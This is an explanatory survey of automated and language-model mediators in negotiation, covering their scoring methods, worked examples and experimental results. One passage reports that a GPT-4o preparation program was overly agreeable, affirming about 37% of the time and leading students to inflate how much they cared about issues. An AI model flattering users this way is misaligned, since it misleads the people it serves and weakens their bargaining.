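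ICANS adds up scores issue by issue, so Thiessen and Loucks advise users to merge linked issues where they can. For example, the number of labourers and the hours each works can become a single issue, the total hours of labour. Merging is practical for two or three issues, but in a contract where every clause affects many others, it would again produce the full list of possible packages.

Thiessen and Loucks saw that a party could cheat by overstating what it would get without a deal. A party can also gain by misstating how it weighs the issues if the program divides improvements equally, though Thiessen and Loucks could think of no advantage in doing so. Suppose the buyer and supplier have tentatively agreed on the even split, worth 50 points to each. If both are honest, the program proposes a high price, fast delivery and a warranty about 64% of the way from the short one to the long one,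 and each side gets 69 points. If the supplier instead claims 45 points for price and 40 for the warranty, rather than 60 and 25, the program sets the warranty halfway. Each side then appears to gain 15 points, but the supplier really gains 22.5.

Thiessen developed ICANS into One Accord, later called Smartsettle. Thiessen and McMahon's *Beyond Win-Win in Cyberspace* illustrates it with an imaginary dispute between an environmental agency and a paper mill. A human facilitator first helps the two sides write an agreement with blanks for the unresolved issues. Each side then enters its preferences on a neutral website, and they exchange offers until they disagree only about whether the agency will guarantee the mill's new scrubber.

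The two sides cannot split the difference on a guarantee, so the program looks for a different package that is worth as much to each side as its own last offer. Both accept it as a tentative deal. The program then improves this deal by almost $90,000 for each side. This last step is Raiffa's post-settlement procedure with a program as the analyst. Thiessen and McMahon report that such improvements averaged 16% for each party in a Cornell study of a similarly complex case. The ICANS experiments that Thiessen and Loucks described in 1992 were also simulations, in which the researchers defined the preferences.

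### Asking people for their preferences

Many people have trouble saying how important one issue is compared with another. One Accord therefore used "even swaps", in which a party names a change on one issue that exactly makes up for a change on another. If the buyer says that moving delivery three-fifths of the way from slow to fast would make up for losing the long warranty, the program can calculate that the warranty matters three-fifths as much as delivery, without the buyer having to assign 30 points to the warranty and 50 to delivery.

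*AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) describes a mediation program that asks users for even less information. Users rank the issues by importance, with ties allowed, and then rank the possible settlements of each issue by preference. In a test with 24 pairs of students, one member of each pair did this while the other distributed 100 points over the issues and gave every settlement a number. Ranking took an average of 3 minutes 32 seconds, and assigning numbers took 5 minutes 6 seconds. The students who ranked also found the task easier, rating it 8.9 out of 10, compared with 7.5 among those who assigned numbers.

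They also rated their answers as more accurate, although rankings contain less information. Those ratings show how confident they felt, but not whether a mediator would make better proposals from their answers. Suppose two job candidates rank monthly salaries of 7,000, 12,000 and 20,000 from worst to best. One only needs 12,000 to pay the rent, and the other wants every extra thousand. They would give the same ranking but accept very different trades.

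### How AutoMed chooses a package

AutoMed turns the rankings into approximate scores by treating the settlements of each issue as evenly spaced. The worst settlement counts as 0 and the best as 1. If an issue has *b* possible settlements, the one in position *i*, counting from the worst, gets (*i* − 1)/(*b* − 1). The program multiplies this by the issue's importance and adds up the results:

score = Σ importance × (*i* − 1)/(*b* − 1).

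Chalamish and Kraus give the example of a candidate comparing two job offers. Neither offer includes a company car, an issue the candidate gives an importance of 2.

| Issue | Importance | First offer | Points | Second offer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 5 | 12,000, second of three | 2.5 | 20,000, best of three | 5 |
| Pension | 3 | insurance plan, best of three | 3 | regular plan, second of three | 1.5 |
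| Promotion | 3 | fast, best of three | 3 | fast, best of three | 3 |
| Car | 2 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Hours | 1 | seven, third of four | 0.67 | nine, worst of four | 0 |
| Total | | | 9.17 | | 9.5 |

According to the formula, the candidate should therefore prefer the second offer. The paper reverses the order because it gives the regular pension no points, which lowers the second offer's score to 8. This error does not affect the method, but it shows how close the two offers are. The even spacing of the values matters just as much. If the candidate thinks 12,000 is nearly as good as 20,000 and rates it 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first offer's score rises to 11.17, well above the second's.

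AutoMed uses these scores only to rank all the packages for each side, starting at 1 for the worst. It then removes the inefficient packages, adds the two ranks of each remaining package, and proposes the one with the highest sum. If two packages tie, it chooses the one whose ranks are closer together. The program never compares one side's points with the other's, so doubling the supplier's points would not change its proposal.

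#### Between the last two offers

During the talks, AutoMed considers only packages that are better for each side than the other side's latest offer. It waits until both sides have made an offer, then suggests a package only if it calculates that the package would improve both sides' positions, or one side's considerably. It does not repeat a suggestion from the previous round.

This rule favours a party that refuses to concede. Suppose the buyer in the three-issue order ranks delivery first, then the warranty, then price, and the supplier ranks them in reverse. The buyer demands everything, while the supplier has conceded fast delivery and offers (50, 85). Only two packages lie between these offers, (80, 60) and (70, 25). The first is better for both, so AutoMed would choose it. If instead the supplier demands everything, while the buyer has conceded the high price and offers (80, 60), the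 packages in between are (50, 85) and (30, 75), and AutoMed would choose (50, 85).

In each case, the side that conceded ends up with the less favourable of the two efficient deals. Chalamish and Kraus acknowledged the problem and planned to make the program account for each side's willingness to compromise. Without that change, a party that understood the rule would do best to concede late, which could delay the agreement the program is supposed to speed up.

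#### Upgrading a signed deal

If the parties sign a deal that AutoMed calculates to be inefficient, it looks for an efficient package that is better for both. The signed deal stands if either party refuses the new package. Suppose the buyer and supplier can settle each issue halfway, and they sign a deal that does so on every issue. With importance levels of 3, 2 and 1, the formula gives each side 3 points for that deal and 4 for a package with a high price, fast delivery and a halfway warranty. AutoMed would therefore propose this package, which is actually worth 65 to the buyer and 72.5 to the supplier, so a rough ranking is enough to find a large joint gain in this example.

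### More agreements, but not necessarily better ones

To test AutoMed, Chalamish and Kraus had 41 pairs of students negotiate a tobacco treaty between Britain and Zimbabwe. The negotiation covered five issues, including the size of a fund to help tobacco growers, and had 432 possible packages. The students had up to 14 two-minute periods. AutoMed mediated for 21 of the pairs.

| | With AutoMed | Without a mediator |
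|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached full agreement | 21 of 21 | 15 of 20 |
| Average length | 5.9 periods | 8.55 periods |
| Britain's satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.9 | 6.65 |
| Zimbabwe's satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.71 | 6.63 |

The differences in agreement and speed were both statistically significant. Seven mediated pairs signed a package that AutoMed had proposed, and 24 of the 42 mediated students either signed such a package or said the program had helped them. But reaching a treaty faster produced little joint gain. Under the experiment's rules, Zimbabwe lost $6 million and Britain earned $5 million in each period without a treaty, so finishing 2.65 periods earlier saved Zimbabwe about $16 million and cost Britain about $13 million.

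Chalamish and Kraus did not measure how much of the possible joint gain the treaties captured. Their instructions gave both countries the same importance levels, so neither could concede an issue it cared less about in return for one it cared more about than the other country did. The parties could gain jointly only through how they settled individual issues, such as by creating a $10 billion fund, which both preferred to no fund. The experiment is good evidence that a program can help people agree before a deadline, but it did not test the kind of trade that Raiffa's students missed.

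### A mediator that is hard to ignore

Lin, Gev and Kraus then built AniMed, which mediates while people talk by video (*Bridging the Gap*). It ranks packages the same way AutoMed does but chooses its proposals differently. When two packages have the same combined rank, AniMed prefers the one more similar to what the parties have just suggested. It also proposes settlements on only some of the issues, because preliminary tests showed that people mostly negotiated that way.

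To find a trade, AniMed looks for two issues that the parties rank very differently. Suppose one neighbour gives the shared patio an importance of 5 and the basketball court 1, while the other gives them 1 and 4. The program might suggest that the first neighbour get their way on the patio and the second on the court. It adds a short message explaining that both could score higher by compromising on these issues.

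An animated figure fills the screen and reads the proposal aloud, so the parties cannot ignore it. The full version also gives each party a calculator to work out what any package is worth to them. Lin and colleagues tested several versions with 65 pairs of students, 13 per group, who negotiated a dispute between neighbours. One efficient package was worth 720 points to each side, or 1,440 in total.

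| Mediator | Average total score | Satisfaction with the deal, 0–4 | Helpfulness of mediator, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AniMed with calculator | 1,404 | 3.31 | 2.00 |
| AniMed without calculator | 1,388 | 3.29 | 1.08 |
| AniMed in plain text | 1,283 | 3.23 | 0.96 |
| AutoMed | 1,241 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
| None | 1,240 | 3.19 | – |

The unmediated pairs reached 86% of that total, and pairs with the full AniMed reached about 97%. Both sides gained, and the differences were statistically significant. This is some of the most direct evidence that a mediator can improve the deals people make, as well as help them agree. AutoMed raised the total by only one point.

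Much of the improvement came from the animated figure. When plain text replaced it, the pairs lost more than 100 of the 164 points that the full version had added. A mediator's proposals help only if the parties consider them, and these students apparently paid more attention to a talking figure that filled the screen. That effect might fade as the novelty wore off. The experiment also covered only one dispute, with small groups of computer science students.

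Pairs with no mediator were almost as satisfied with their deals as mediated pairs, who had scored much higher, and the difference in satisfaction was not significant.

### Language models in an angry dispute

AutoMed and AniMed could process only the offers that people entered from a list, whereas a language model can process the conversation itself. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) used 164 disputes to compare a language-model mediator with untrained human mediators and with no mediator.

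In each dispute, the buyer of a basketball jersey believed that the seller had sent the wrong one, and the seller believed that the buyer had misread the listing. They had to settle whether the seller would give a refund, whether each would withdraw a bad review of the other, and who would apologise. People recruited online played the sellers, and a language model, GPT-4o, always played the buyer. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to their preferences, and could earn a bonus for achieving what they had said was important.

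The mediator could write a message after anything either side wrote. In the language-model version, a small model rated from 1 to 10 whether it was time to intervene, and GPT-5, a larger model, wrote a message if the rating was above 7. Both the human and language-model mediators could see how each side had divided its points.

| | Language model | Untrained human | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
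| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended with a party walking away | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Openings at which the mediator suggested a trade | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in walk-away rates were not statistically significant. With about 50 disputes in each group, two rates would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to be significant. The language model clearly suggested more trades, though. In one message, it proposed two packages. The first included an apology from the buyer, a withdrawn or updated review from the seller, and 20% store credit. The second included a full refund for the returned jersey. Human mediators tended to remind the parties that both would have to compromise, without proposing how.

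The human mediators had the same information about preferences as the model, so they knew enough to propose trades, but they may have lacked training or time. They intervened almost as often as the model, 6.2 times per dispute compared with 7.1. They were recruited online, however, and professionals would probably have proposed more trades.

#### Where there was more to gain

Hale and Gratch measured how much room the parties had for trades by comparing their weights on the four issues. The measure is 0 if both sides divide their points in the same way, and 1 if neither side gives any points to an issue the other values. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund and between 13 and 16 to each of the other issues. Sellers gave an average of 39 points to the refund and 30 to the removal of the buyer's review. A seller with the average weights would score only about 0.08 on the measure. A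 seller who gave 70 points to the removal of the buyer's review and 10 to each of the other issues would score about 0.59, because that seller could grant a refund in return for the removal.

The model's advantage over the human mediators in joint points grew as this measure rose, but the effect was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.056). If the two kinds of mediator were alike in this respect, a result at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in 18. The analysis also left out the disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that the language model was better than no mediator. A walk-away counted as zero points for both sides, so a higher average could mean that more pairs reached a deal rather than that the deals contained better trades.

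The model calmed the sellers down. The negative emotion in their messages, rated from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before its interventions to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators made no significant difference. Another language model assigned these ratings, which agreed moderately with people's ratings of anger but hardly at all with their ratings of sadness or fear. Calmer sellers should find it easier to consider a trade, but the experiment does not show that this is why joint points rose.

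#### When the mediator cannot see the preferences

A mediator in a real dispute would not start with both sides' points, and *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading language models without them. Each model mediated between other language models playing the parties, and saw the background, the issues and the conversation, but not what either side wanted most. The researchers based 40 scenarios on real conflicts and kept only those in which the parties failed to agree in three attempts without a mediator. They also varied the parties' culture, temper and number.

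They measured agreement from 0 to 1, averaged over the topics in dispute, and calculated how much of the remaining gap the mediator closed:

gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without).

The best model closed about a third of the gap between what the parties would reach by themselves and the maximum of 1. For example, it would raise 0.4 to 0.6. The selected conflicts were unusually hard, so this does not mean that a mediator would fail in two-thirds of ordinary disputes.

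The measure rewards any agreement, so the even split in the buyer's order would count as complete agreement, just like (80, 60). *ProMediate* (2025) used similar simulated negotiations in six scenarios and included a baseline without a mediator. Yun and colleagues found that their scoring method matched expert judgements more than twice as well as *ProMediate*'s, because it rated a topic only when the parties were discussing it. Simulations also cannot show whether people would trust the mediator or get tired of it.

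### Preparing each party separately

Mediators often meet each party before the joint talks, as Raiffa's Norman Altman did. But *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive discussions before the first session in civil cases and 61% in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built a program based on GPT-4o to hold these discussions. One part talks with the party, another estimates what the party wants, a third checks each message before the party sees it, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator.

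In the first of two studies, 38 students prepared for a dispute with roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the program for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The program estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. If that result holds in other disputes, a short conversation could replace a score sheet that many people would struggle to fill in.

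The program was also too agreeable. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, roughly twice the rate of the human mediators. Students rated the issues as slightly more important after talking to the program (up 0.20 on a five-point scale) and less important after talking to a person (down 0.36). A party that cares more about every issue after preparing has less to concede in a trade.

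Bergen and Kraus then told the program to challenge vague answers and ask whether the party's hopes were realistic. In a second study with 22 students, only 17% of its messages were affirming. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but the rise in their trust was no longer significant. Neither study included the negotiation, so they could not test whether either kind of preparation led to better deals. The program also could not find trades because it spoke to only one party, and a mediator would have to combine the reports from both sides to find them.

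### A second attempt at improving signed deals

Programs that improve signed deals had a poor record before language models. *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, by Rangaswamy and Shell, presents Negotiation Assistant, a program that suggests better packages once the parties agree. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, by Yang and Nyarko (2026), reports that of 14 pairs who reached this stage with an inefficient deal, six reopened it and three improved it. Yang and Nyarko also cite a larger study of INSPIRE, in which 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient deals improved them, or about one in eight, a rate similar to what Cray and Kersten had found.

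Yang and Nyarko blame the programs' procedure more than the idea behind them. Both programs calculated their suggestions from preferences that people had entered before the talks, but some people changed their minds while bargaining. To improve their deal, the parties also had to resume negotiating with each other, which Negotiation Assistant's users found uncomfortable.

Their own experiment removed both obstacles. In it, 344 participants negotiated in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In half of the conditions, the first deal was final. In the other half, after the pair had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a new one, which took effect only if both accepted it. The model could read the first deal and the conversation, but not the participants' private instructions. Pairs accepted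 its proposal 87% of the time. Pairs with this extra stage rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs without it.

The proposals rarely changed the price but usually added other terms, which the participants' own deals almost never contained. AutoMed could not add terms because it had to choose from a fixed list of settlements. Kissinger's division of control over a road was far more inventive, but a program that can add issues is no longer limited to trades the parties have already thought of.

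#### Why people might be franker after signing

Yang and Nyarko attribute the result partly to the fact that being frank is safer once a deal is signed. A buyer who hid an upcoming product launch while negotiating the price can then mention the deadline, and the seller may also want a quick sale. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers competed for a project and knew which location the buyer preferred. When that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, 94% of winners recommended it after the auction, but only 42% of bidders recommended it beforehand.

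The buyer's secret loses its value only if the seller cannot reopen the price, and the experiment prevented the seller from doing so. The seller could still refuse any improvement that did not include an extra payment. How often both sides accepted suggests that this was rare, but the participants had little reason to hold out. They would not meet again, and their instructions stressed that they were not competing with each other for the bonus. They could also paste their private instructions straight into the interview, whereas a company has no document describing its interests that it can safely hand over.

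Acceptance is weaker evidence than a score sheet, because people may accept a neutral proposal without working out what it is worth to them. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the mediator from the effect of a second chance, because pairs in the control group had no opportunity to improve their deals by themselves. To test whether an independent third party was necessary, researchers would have to give some pairs the same extra time and a prompt to look for terms that would help both, but no mediator.

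Outside the laboratory, a company would run the program, which raises another question about confidentiality. Yang and Nyarko call the program an "information fiduciary", a recipient of secrets with a duty not to use them against the person who disclosed them. Critics of the idea object that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Defenders reply that the law already handles people with duties to several clients. Yang and Nyarko consider the conflict less serious in their experiment, where the program served two people in one sale and did not make money from what they told it.

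Hale and Gratch, Bergen and Kraus, and Yang and Nyarko all used models that newer ones now outperform. A stronger model might propose better packages or draw out preferences more skilfully, but it would not necessarily make people more willing to tell the truth.

### In use outside the laboratory

In 2019 the Law Gazette reported that parties had used a much simpler version of Smartsettle to settle a claim in England's online civil court over about £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course. The case had been open for three months, and telephone mediation had failed. Graham Ross, the mediator who introduced the parties to the program, said they settled within an hour of first using it.

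Each side made visible offers by moving a marker along a scale, and also entered secret bids. The program used these to choose a figure within the range that both would accept. It gave the better end of that range to the side that had made more effort to settle, rewarding the concessions that AutoMed's rule penalises. Thiessen (2017), whose company sells Smartsettle, calls its server an "unbiased, super intelligent and totally trusted automated mediator", but one quick settlement is weak evidence for that. The program saved the parties a hearing, but it had no trades to find because they disagreed only about a sum of money.
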